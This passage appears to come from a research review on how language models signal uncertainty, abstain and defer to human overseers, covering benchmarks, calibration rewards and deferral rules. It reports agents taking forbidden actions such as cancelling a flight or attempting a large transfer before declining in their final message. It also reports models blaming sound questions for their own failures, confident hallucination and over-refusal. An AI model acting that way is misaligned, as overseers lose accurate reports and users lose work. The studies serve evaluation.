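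The largest change came from Qwen3-235B on reasoning tasks. Its versions with and without extended thinking were about equally accurate, but the version without it scored 84.8 on recognising its own limits, so it labelled at least 73 per cent of its failures correctly. The thinking version scored 0.0, so it labelled none of its failures correctly.

Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning training makes a model strongly expect every problem to have a solution, so it tends to find fault with the question when it fails. The F1 scores can't confirm this explanation, because the score for the model's own limits would also be zero if it had confidently given wrong answers to all the problems it failed.

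The benchmark includes five sizes of Qwen3, each with and without thinking. With thinking, the score for own limits fell at all five sizes on reasoning tasks but rose at three on knowledge tasks. Again, thinking seems less harmful when the model has to notice a missing fact. But GPT-5 mini, which also uses extended thinking, had the best score for own limits on reasoning tasks of all 18 models.

### Blaming the wrong side

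Models made mistakes in both directions. In one faulty problem, Marissa makes three quarters as many pounds of chocolates in an hour as Ruiz makes in two hours, and the task is to find how much they make together in a 12-hour day. The problem doesn't give the amount either of them makes. Models often introduced symbols for the missing amounts and then attributed their failure to their own inability to work them out. An overseer who believed them might pass the problem to a stronger model, which couldn't solve it either.

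Another question asks which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer that a model is unlikely to have memorized, but models often called the question vague or unverifiable. An overseer would then ask the user to clarify a clear question instead of checking the page's edit history, which could settle it.

Asking models for a reason didn't seem to make them refuse more often. Ren and colleagues compared their instructions with a version that allowed only a plain "I don't know". Accuracy was similar, and in the models they examined, the two labels combined were about as common as refusals with the plain version. The errors come mainly from explaining refusals badly. Ren and colleagues reduced these errors in two smaller models through reinforcement learning.

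### What the labels leave out

The answerable and faulty questions in UA-Bench come from different datasets, so a model may be able to guess which kind a question is from its style. In the knowledge tasks, the answerable questions come from GAIA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. The faulty ones are SelfAware's unanswerable questions, such as whether we are alone in the universe. A model could sort many of the questions correctly by treating those about specific facts as answerable and philosophical ones as faulty, without assessing what it knows.

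In the reasoning tasks, a problem's difficulty may indicate whether it is answerable. The answerable problems are at the level of mathematical olympiads, while the faulty ones are school and competition problems with a condition removed. A model could do well by answering that a problem is beyond its ability when it looks hard and that the question is faulty when it looks easy.

*Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) raises the same concern about similar tests, warning that many unanswerable questions have distinctive features that models can use as shortcuts. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) avoids the problem by deleting a single example from a solvable puzzle, so each unanswerable puzzle has an almost identical solvable partner. AbstentionBench similarly removes the information before the final question in three of its mathematics and science datasets. UA-Bench would be more convincing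 if it did the same.

The scoring also makes models hard to compare. Each model is tested on "model uncertain" only with the questions it failed, which differ between models. Declining an answerable question counts as a failure even if the model could have answered it, so excessive caution lowers a model's accuracy but not its score for recognising its own limits. GPT-5 mini's accuracy of 2.4 per cent on knowledge tasks may partly reflect such caution.

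The bigger gap for separating ignorance from chance is that UA-Bench has no test of a known fair chance. The instructions limit its "data uncertain" category to ambiguous or incomplete questions, although the name sounds like the usual term for chance. Ren and colleagues say that their two categories differ from the aleatoric and epistemic kinds of uncertainty.

Suppose a model has to say whether a fair coin will land heads on the next toss. The question is clear and complete, so "data uncertain" doesn't fit. No tool can predict the result, so "model uncertain" doesn't fit either, though it clearly fits the birth question. Answering "heads" would be a guess. So a high score on UA-Bench would show that a model can tell whether to search or ask the user, but not that it can tell when neither would help.

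A fourth output for outcomes that are not yet settled would fill this gap. Ideally, the test would use paired questions, one about the next toss of a fair coin and the other about a toss whose result is already in a public record. The questions would differ by only a few words, but an overseer could look up only the second result.

### Agents that should stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, stop before they make a mistake. A person can correct a wrong answer in a conversation before anyone acts on it, but an agent may already have sent the money or cancelled the flight. The test uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair can be completed as requested. The other differs by one change that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification, such as a missing detail, a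 broken tool or two records that contradict each other.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so it must decline when it should and only when it should. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts with probability q regardless of the task gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25 per cent.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 per cent. Gemini completed more of the tasks it should have completed (90.5 per cent, against 76.5 for Claude), but Claude stopped in more of the tasks where it should have stopped (79.0 per cent, against 65.4 for Gemini). Across all the models, the averages were 80.6 per cent for completing and 59.1 per cent for stopping, so most agents were too willing to act.

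Stopping was hardest when sources of evidence conflicted, where agents got an average of 28 per cent of the pairs right, and easiest when they lacked a necessary tool, at 67 per cent. Agents were no better at stopping when the task would change something than when it only required a report. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign.

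In the most dangerous failures, which occurred in 2.6 per cent of the tasks that called for stopping, the agent's final message declined the task after the agent had already taken a forbidden action or, in a few cases, delivered a report it should have withheld. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another task, three models tried to transfer 5 million dollars and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. An overseer who read only the final message could miss such actions, so Liu and colleagues also check the record of tool calls.

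Their pairs avoid the differences in style that weaken UA-Bench, but language models wrote the tasks, and each tested model attempted each task only once. Three people checked 100 pairs and rated 94 to 98 per cent of them as well designed. An agent could pass by asking for clarification, but the main scores don't separately measure how well it identified the cause.

### Factual tests that penalise wrong answers

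To discourage guessing, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, subtract a point for each wrong answer. The test has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and the instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. The score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

Declining earns zero under this rule. A guess between two equally likely answers also earns zero on average, so a model gains nothing by guessing on the birth question.

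When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting answered more questions correctly, 39 per cent against Claude's 36 per cent, but it gave wrong answers to about 49 per cent of all the questions.

Scores are now much higher. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy. It answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, and its score implies that it answers about 12 per cent wrongly. It declines or only partly answers the other 9 per cent. An overseer who accepted every answer it gave would be misled about one time in eight.

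The test also reports a hallucination rate: of the questions a model did not answer fully correctly, the share it answered wrongly. Fable 5.2's rate is over half, so even the leading model usually guesses wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4 per cent.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little. On the earlier version of *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 44, but MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent. MiniCPM5-1B has only about a billion parameters. It presumably declined nearly everything it couldn't answer and may have known very little.

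Some developers now report abstention. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of Arabic-centred models, compares them with three leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. The Jais models mostly declined to answer when they couldn't give the right answer, while two of the three leading models almost always guessed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without reference material. Mythos 5.1 gives more correct answers, so it would rank higher on a benchmark that counted only those, but it also gives more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

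## Training models to state the source of their uncertainty

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" and to give a reason, but most tests give that reply no more credit than a wrong answer. If each right answer earns one point, a model that guesses on every coin and birth question in the earlier 200-question example scores about 100, while one that always says "I don't know" scores zero.

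Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this grading is a main reason why models still state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale and can give partial credit, but it may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. They argue that a few extra tests for false answers won't change much as long as a model that always guesses beats an otherwise identical, more honest one on the main leaderboards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models.

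The guesses start in initial training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has had only this training to give false answers on at least 20 per cent of them. Later training could teach the model to decline instead, but often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

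### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. The one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

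Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, a model that answers readily scores best when the penalty is small, and one that often abstains scores best when it is large. Stating the threshold lets the same model do best at every threshold by answering whenever its confidence is high enough. They would also apply the rule to the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and not only to special tests of false answers.

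The rule discourages guessing, but it treats the coin question and the birth question alike. The model has a 50 per cent chance of being right on either. With a threshold of 0.75, it would lose one point on average by answering either question, so it should decline both. With a threshold of 0.4, it should answer both. No threshold separates them, because the score depends only on the probability of being right. At 0.75, the overseer in the 200-question example would receive 200 identical refusals and would still have to choose at random which ones to look up.

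*Why language models hallucinate*, a summary on OpenAI's website, notes that some questions are inherently unanswerable and that a model can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining avoids a false answer, but it gives no reason. The paper it summarizes leaves out questions whose intended meaning is hidden from the model, and suggests adding them as an extension related to aleatoric uncertainty.

### Rewarding an accurate percentage

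A model can give more information by stating a percentage with each answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models to do this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Reinforcement learning has a model try many answers and makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR subtracts a Brier penalty:

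reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

The y term is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one can bring this problem back, even with the y term. An honest answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0.

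Any given percentage has the same expected reward for the coin as for the birth dates, and the best choice for both is 50 per cent. Damani and colleagues say in a footnote that their formulation doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Their models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before giving the percentage, which could mention a missing fact or an open outcome. But the reward depends only on the answer and the percentage, so it is the same whether or not the stated reason is right.

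In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, which included both, one or neither of the two that contained the necessary facts. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Other collections: accuracy | Calibration error |
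|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other subjects, the error was about half that of the original model but still large. The reward accounted for most of the improvement. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for right answers lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

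Guo and colleagues, whose error labels appeared earlier, use a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. This equals the RLCR reward, since 1 − (q − 1)² = 2q − q². Training with this reward lowered the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.383 to 0.049 and its average stated confidence from 87 to 40 per cent.

### Rewarding the right reason

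To teach a model to name the source of its uncertainty, the reward has to depend on the source. Ren and colleagues, who built UA-Bench, do this with mathematics problems in three versions:

- **Ordinary problems** keep their original wording and have a known answer.
- **Problems that are too hard** have a unique answer, but one that should be very difficult to find without a calculator or a program. The right output is "model uncertain".
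- **Incomplete problems** lack a condition needed to solve them. The right output is "data uncertain".

GPT-5 mini rewrote the problems, and GPT-4o mini checked whether each new version had a unique answer. The training set had 2,852 ordinary problems, 1,594 that were too hard and 554 that were incomplete. The reward was +1 for a right answer or label, 0 for outputting "model uncertain" when that was not the right output, and −1 for any other output.

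On an ordinary problem, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering beats "model uncertain" when p is above one half. A one-point penalty gives the same threshold. With the labels for the other two versions, a model also loses a point for finding fault with a sound but difficult problem, which the earlier rewards do not penalize.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Faulty questions (F1) | Own limits (F1) |
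|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 72.3 → 73.4 | 68.6 → 68.5 | 23.3 → 53.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, knowledge | 6.1 → 7.0 | 67.6 → 69.0 | 7.6 → 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 77.7 → 77.9 | 47.4 → 66.2 | 18.7 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, knowledge | 5.3 → 5.8 | 60.8 → 71.2 | 35.6 → 54.1 |

The table gives percentage scores on UA-Bench before and after training. Both models became much better at identifying their own limits on reasoning tasks. One problem is to find the number of ways to place 2,500 chess kings on a 100 × 100 board under certain conditions. Before training, the model attributed its failure to the problem's supposed lack of a closed form. After training, it still couldn't find the answer, which is 2, but it correctly gave "model uncertain" as the reason.

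The models probably did not just learn to use "model uncertain" more often for everything, even though the reward makes it the safer label because it never loses a point. If they had, they would also have used it on faulty questions, and their scores on those would probably have fallen. Those scores held steady for the smaller model and rose for the larger one.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues trained the 4B model on answerable problems alone, and the results support the argument about incentives. Its accuracy on reasoning tasks barely changed, at 72.7 per cent, but its score for faulty questions dropped from 68.6 to 21.4 and its score for its own limits dropped from 23.3 to 13.3.

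Like UA-Bench, this training has no questions with an open outcome. A program could generate any number of them to train the fourth output suggested earlier. Their wording would have to vary, though, or the model might only learn to give that output whenever a question contained the word "coin".

### Flagging doubt during the reasoning

A percentage at the end of an answer comes too late to change the reasoning that led to it, so Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker meaning "uncertain" wherever its confidence in a fact was low. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and −2 without it, and overusing the marker brought a further penalty. With these rewards, a model scores best by writing the marker when its chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Its chance is below that for both the coin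 and the birth dates, so both should get the marker.

The published averages over six sets of factual questions imply that, after training, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from about 46 to 82 per cent and the share of right answers with one rose from about 3 to 36 per cent. An overseer who investigated every marker would catch most of the errors but would also check more than a third of the right answers. Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 28.5 per cent. Some of that gain may come from formatting, because only 59 per cent of the original model's replies contained a final answer line, while nearly all of the trained model's replies did.

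The researchers then used the trained signals to decide when to search for documents. On five sets of questions, the model trained to state percentages searched for 48 per cent of them and got 41.6 per cent exactly right. The model trained to use the marker searched for 61 per cent and got 40.9 per cent right. A baseline that searched every time got 28.4 per cent right. Searching can reduce accuracy on questions a model can already answer. On TriviaQA, always searching lowered the baseline's score from 54.8 to 43.0 per cent. Low confidence is usually a good reason to search on these questions because their answers are on record, but the same rule would trigger a useless search if the question were how a coin toss will land.

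### Making a model uncertain on purpose

All these methods need questions that the model gets wrong, and such questions are becoming scarce. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rose from below 10 to over 60 per cent within a year of its release. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* avoids this shortage by training a probe on a copy of the model altered to be unsure about easy questions.

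The researchers altered the copies in two ways. Dropout adds random noise to the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. Unlearning runs training in reverse on easy science questions, so the copy gets worse at them. The researchers trained the probes on 1,000 easy questions and tested them on two harder multiple-choice sets, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Across three models and two probe positions, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 comparisons and unlearning in 10.

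For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, dropout lowered the question-only probe's Brier penalty from 0.719 to 0.267. The model got 24.7 per cent of these questions right, so a constant forecast of 24.7 per cent would have had a penalty of only 0.186. The probe had no access to the model's accuracy, but the comparison suggests that most of the gain came from lower confidence overall. The probe's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose only from 0.550 to 0.592, and dropout lowered the AUROC in half of the 12 comparisons.

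In a further experiment, the researchers trained probes to recognise ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and used them to predict errors on the two hard sets. The Brier score improved in eight of 12 comparisons, but the ranking of likely errors often got worse. For Llama on GPQA, the AUROC of the probe that reads the finished answer fell from 0.685 to 0.435, which is worse than guessing. So a probe that detects ambiguity doesn't also reliably detect ignorance. The model may represent the two differently, but AmbigQA questions also differ in style from multiple-choice science questions, which could explain part of the failure.

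### Self-knowledge or a habit of phrasing?

A trained model may have learned to judge what it knows, or it may have learned which phrases go with which kinds of question. Both would produce the same replies on questions like those in training, so testing the model on new subjects is a better way to tell them apart.

The instructions for writing the too-hard problems in Ren and colleagues' training set suggest features such as bounds of a million or more and answers to a set number of decimal places, so a model could learn to say "model uncertain" whenever it saw them. That can't explain the whole improvement on reasoning tasks, because the test uses olympiad problems that nobody rewrote, and the label is right only if the model fails to solve them. On the knowledge tasks, which are further from the training data, the 4B model scored only 20.7 for its own limits, which implies that it cited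 them in at most about 17 per cent of its failures. The average of its two scores on those tasks, 44.9, is below the 50 that a model would get by never answering and choosing between the labels at random. The 8B model carried over more of what it learned, scoring 54.1 for its own limits.

RLCR offers stronger evidence of self-knowledge. On the six unfamiliar collections, the AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the original model. Lowering every percentage by the same amount couldn't produce this gain, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence. The model had learned something about which questions it could answer, but its percentages were often inconsistent. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question from an unfamiliar collection, the confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100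 per cent.

Guo and colleagues compared the model's stated confidence with how often it got the same question right over repeated attempts. Training raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.52. It barely changed the structure of the hidden states at the confidence figure, so they suggest that it sharpened a signal the model already had. Training for the marker changed the later layers much more. However, a model can also reach a low calibration error by giving low confidence out of habit. A Qwen model they trained with the same reward had a calibration error of only 0.039, but it gave low confidence for most of its answers.

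Over-refusal is another sign that a model expresses doubt out of habit, since such a model will also express doubt about questions it can answer. Ren and colleagues' models did not appear to over-refuse on reasoning tasks, where accuracy would have dropped if they had started declining many problems they could solve. On knowledge tasks, their accuracy was already so low that it could hardly reveal such a change. The marker did spread to many correct answers. Dropout had a similar side effect on easy science questions, of which Microsoft's Phi-4 got 97.9 per cent right. The calibration error of the probe that reads only the question rose from 0.065 to 0.267 because the probe now underestimated the chance that the model would answer correctly.

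Kalai and colleagues' thresholds provide a further check on whether a model can judge its own knowledge. If it can, it should decline more often as the stated threshold rises, and at a threshold of 0.9 at least 90 per cent of the answers it still gives should be right. A model with a fixed habit of declining certain topics would decline the same questions at every threshold.

Labels for ignorance also go out of date, because "model uncertain" is the right output for a hard problem only until the model learns to solve it. In Ren and colleagues' training data, the label is fixed when the problem is rewritten, and the rewriting doesn't supply an answer, so a model that did solve the problem would apparently lose a point for giving its answer. But on UA-Bench itself, the label is based on each model's own failures. RLCR avoids outdated labels by grading the model's current answer at every training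 step, so the target for the model's confidence changes as the model improves. Damani and colleagues suggest that this constant adjustment may be one reason the method works on new subjects.

The right reply about a fair coin, by contrast, stays the same however much the model learns. A developer could use this difference to test whether a model that says it doesn't know the two birth dates is judging its own knowledge. The developer would teach it the dates in further training, without any examples of how to express doubt, and ask both questions again. A model that judges its own knowledge should now answer the birth question and still call the coin unpredictable. If it still says it doesn't know the dates, it has learned to repeat a phrase instead of judging what it knows.

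## When a human overseer should take over

Even if a model passes that test and reports its ignorance accurately, someone still has to decide which questions a person should take over, a step researchers call deferral. Low confidence alone isn't a good enough reason to hand over a question, because checking takes time and the person may do no better than the model.

### Chow's rule

The classical answer is a rule that Chow published in 1970. It assumes that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining to answer costs a fixed amount c, which is less than one half. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. The model should therefore decline whenever

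p < 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The model answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80 per cent, answers no if it is below 20 per cent, and declines to answer in between. It doesn't need the exact probability, since 88 and 96 per cent lead to the same answer.

Kalai and colleagues use the same logic in the confidence thresholds they propose for tests. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) also uses it, applying Chow's rule to agents that write queries for medical databases. The paper notes that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are calibrated, so it calibrates them before applying the threshold.

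Chow's rule treats the coin question and the birth question the same way, because its penalty for declining doesn't depend on what happens after the model declines. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes the rule as a special case of deferral in which the second decision-maker is always right. That assumption is reasonable for the birth question if the second decision-maker has a biographical dictionary, but nobody can always be right about a coin toss.

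### Comparing the model with the person

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the loss the actual decision-maker would incur, and called this approach learning to defer. They imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's answer. They prove that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the decision-maker has the same loss on every question.

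Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad. The model should defer if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that particular case. They add that the rule can include a cost for consulting the expert. If h is the person's probability of being right and k is the cost of a check, then

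gain from deferring = h − p − k,

and the model should defer when the gain is positive.

Suppose a model is 50 per cent sure of each of its answers to 500 questions about recorded facts and 500 about fair coins. A right answer earns 1 point and each check deducts 0.1. The person checking gets 90 per cent of the factual questions right.

| | Recorded facts | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of being right (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
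| Person's chance of being right (h) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cost of a check (k) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gain from deferring one question | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Deferring all 1,000 questions gains 150 on the facts and loses 50 on the coins, for a net gain of 100. Deferring only the facts gains 150. Chow's rule must defer all the questions or none, because the model is equally confident about every one.

Deferring only the questions about facts has an advantage of 50 over deferring everything because it avoids 500 useless checks, so the advantage grows with the penalty per check. If the penalty were 0.3, deferring everything would lose 100, while deferring only the questions about facts would still gain 50. At a penalty of 0.1, deferring everything is worse than deferring nothing if fewer than a quarter of the questions are about facts.

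When each check subtracts little from the total gain, a detector of ignorance has to be fairly good to be worth using. One that flags 70 per cent of the facts and 20 per cent of the coins would gain 95, slightly less than deferring everything. If each check subtracted 0.3, the same detector would gain 5, while deferring everything would lose 100.

### Predicting the person's success directly

The formula has no term for ignorance or chance, so one could argue that the distinction is unnecessary and that a program should learn from past cases how often people get each kind of question right. In a version of this that Mozannar and Sontag describe, one model answers the question, another predicts whether the expert would be right, and the more confident of the two determines who decides. They prefer to train the answering and deferring parts together, so that a simple model can concentrate on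 the cases the expert finds hard.

Learning from people's past performance works well where there are good records, as there may be in content moderation or the reading of chest X-rays. With enough past questions about facts and coin tosses, a program would learn that people get 90 per cent of the factual questions and 50 per cent of the coin tosses right, without any concept of chance. It would also learn about a doctor's weakness with unpigmented melanomas. A detector that detected only the model's ignorance would send those cases to a doctor who couldn't help. Defining ignorance relative to an overseer avoids this mistake, but applying the definition requires some idea of what the overseer can do.

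The approach fails on new tasks, because the program needs examples of people's decisions and the right answers. A chatbot receives questions on almost any subject, and its overseers have different skills. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, since these tend to follow common patterns. This helps when the overseer is unfamiliar, but the program still lacks examples for new kinds of question. Records of an overseer's decisions also become outdated when the overseer gets access to a new database.

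Without records of past success, the source of the uncertainty is a reasonable guide to whether a person would succeed. Someone with a good library can probably find the birth dates of two historical figures, even if nobody has asked about them before, but a person can't predict the toss of a fair coin. A system could start with such estimates and replace them with measured success rates as these become available.

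There is some evidence that learned deferral works poorly on unfamiliar data. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five that defer when an uncertainty score passes a threshold. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in a collection of 101,442 photographs. If a method defers the right images, its accuracy on the remaining ones should rise. With both learned methods, accuracy rose at first but began to fall after about 15 per cent of the images had been deferred with one and about 40 per cent with the other. One of them had learned to defer mainly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added visual noise, that method consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly.

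Some of the uncertainty scores did better, and two of the five still worked as expected on the noisy images. But the study tested image classifiers, not language models, and neither learned method accounted for how often a doctor would be right. The study is therefore better evidence against training a model to defer without considering human accuracy than against predicting when a human will succeed.

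### A response for each source of uncertainty

Handing over to a person is only one possible response, and often not the cheapest.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Which of two people was born first | Look it up |
| Missing computation | The thousandth digit of π | Run a program |
| Ambiguity | When a film came out, with no country given | Ask the user |
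| Several right answers | A prime number below 20 | Give one, or list them |
| Chance | The next toss of a fair coin | State the odds and plan for both outcomes |
| A choice that belongs to someone else | Whether to have a risky operation | Escalate to that person |

The wrong response to uncertainty wastes effort. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that retrieving documents can't resolve a user's incomplete request, and that asking users for facts they may not know tries their patience without reducing the model's ignorance.

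The right response can change during a conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues note that uncertainty that looks like a lack of knowledge may turn out to be irreducible if a search doesn't help. If a search for the two birth dates finds nothing, the model could refer the question to a historian. If the historian finds nothing either, the overseer should treat the answer like a coin toss.

Planning for both outcomes means choosing an action that is acceptable either way. Suppose the best available forecast gives a 50 per cent chance of rain at an outdoor wedding. Rain would cause 1,000 pounds of damage, and hiring a tent to prevent that damage costs 200. Studying the forecast for another hour wouldn't help the couple, and their expected loss without the tent is 500 pounds, so they should hire it.

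An overseer may also be able to change the odds. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) proposes a system that splits the variance of the final outcome into two parts, one from the model's ignorance and one from the randomness of the patient's condition, and gives both figures to the doctor taking over. The paper notes that careful treatment can reduce the second part, even though more knowledge about the model can't. A high figure for chance is therefore a reason for the doctor to look for a treatment that makes a bad outcome less likely, instead of trying to predict the outcome more accurately.

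### Asking the user in time

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has an agent give numerical scores at every step for its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about whether the user's request is complete. If the uncertainty score reaches a threshold, the program makes the agent ask the user. An agent told to "find me a shirt" should ask about colour and size. If the request is complete but the shop sells many similar shirts, the agent should continue carefully.

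Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which left out something essential. On the household tasks, the average F1 for asking when necessary was 73 per cent higher than with a single confidence figure and 36 per cent higher than with a method that also records the agent's earlier confidence. These are relative gains, and an agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of 67 per cent, so they don't show on their own that the method is good enough to use. The first number still mixes ignorance with chance.

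An agent that decides to ask also has to choose a question. Lin and colleagues describe choosing the one with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(goal) − average H(goal after the answer).

If a shirt could be any of four equally likely colours and either of two equally likely sizes, asking about the colour removes 2 bits of uncertainty and asking about the size removes 1. But if the shop has only white shirts, the colour question won't affect the purchase, so the agent should ask about the size. It should ask only if the gain is worth the interruption. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a similar condition and also requires that the question be likely to improve what the agent does with its tools.

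Models usually ask too few clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that they can often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when answering one. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which ten models asked too few questions, and even fewer as the conversation went on. In another test they cite, agents tended to invent missing details for their tools.

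The timing of a handover also matters with agents. Lin and colleagues point out that two agents can be equally likely to fail although one needs only a short clarifying question and the other is already beyond help. An overseer should therefore consider how much stepping in would improve the outcome, as well as how likely the agent is to fail. Waiting can provide more evidence about whether the agent needs help, but the agent may meanwhile do something that nobody can undo. For example, an agent with contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight should ask about them before it cancels the old booking.

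### How people react to expressions of doubt

Overseers often see a phrase instead of a probability, and small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it followed "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent after "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but the difference between the extremes is still far too large to be an accident of sampling.

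The evidence is mixed on whether hedging leads to better decisions. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which hedging lowered people's confidence and acceptance but didn't improve accuracy.

Hedging can make people more suspicious of every answer, so that they accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and users accept 90 per cent of each. If it hedges on everything and acceptance falls to 60 per cent, users accept 18 wrong answers instead of 27, but also 42 right ones instead of 63. Hedging is useful only if it appears more often on the wrong answers.

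Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied people's behaviour outside the laboratory by using a language model to classify the user's next message in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. When the chatbot had made a claim the user could check, 28.7 per cent of users questioned or disputed it. Expressions of uncertainty were associated with both reactions, slightly more with questioning than with disputing. The association was clearer in requests for technical help.

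Most of the users who questioned an answer probably didn't get new evidence. Biswas and Lin count a message such as "Are you sure?" as checking, but the reply comes from the same system that made the claim. Only 1.33 per cent of the chatbots' answers contained a written web address, although 31.9 per cent referred to research, experts or some other authority. Users may have looked things up elsewhere, which the records don't show.

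Phrases such as "very likely" can mislead even a careful reader, because models and people use them differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 phrases from earlier psychological studies. They then had models use such phrases in their answers and calculated the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions.

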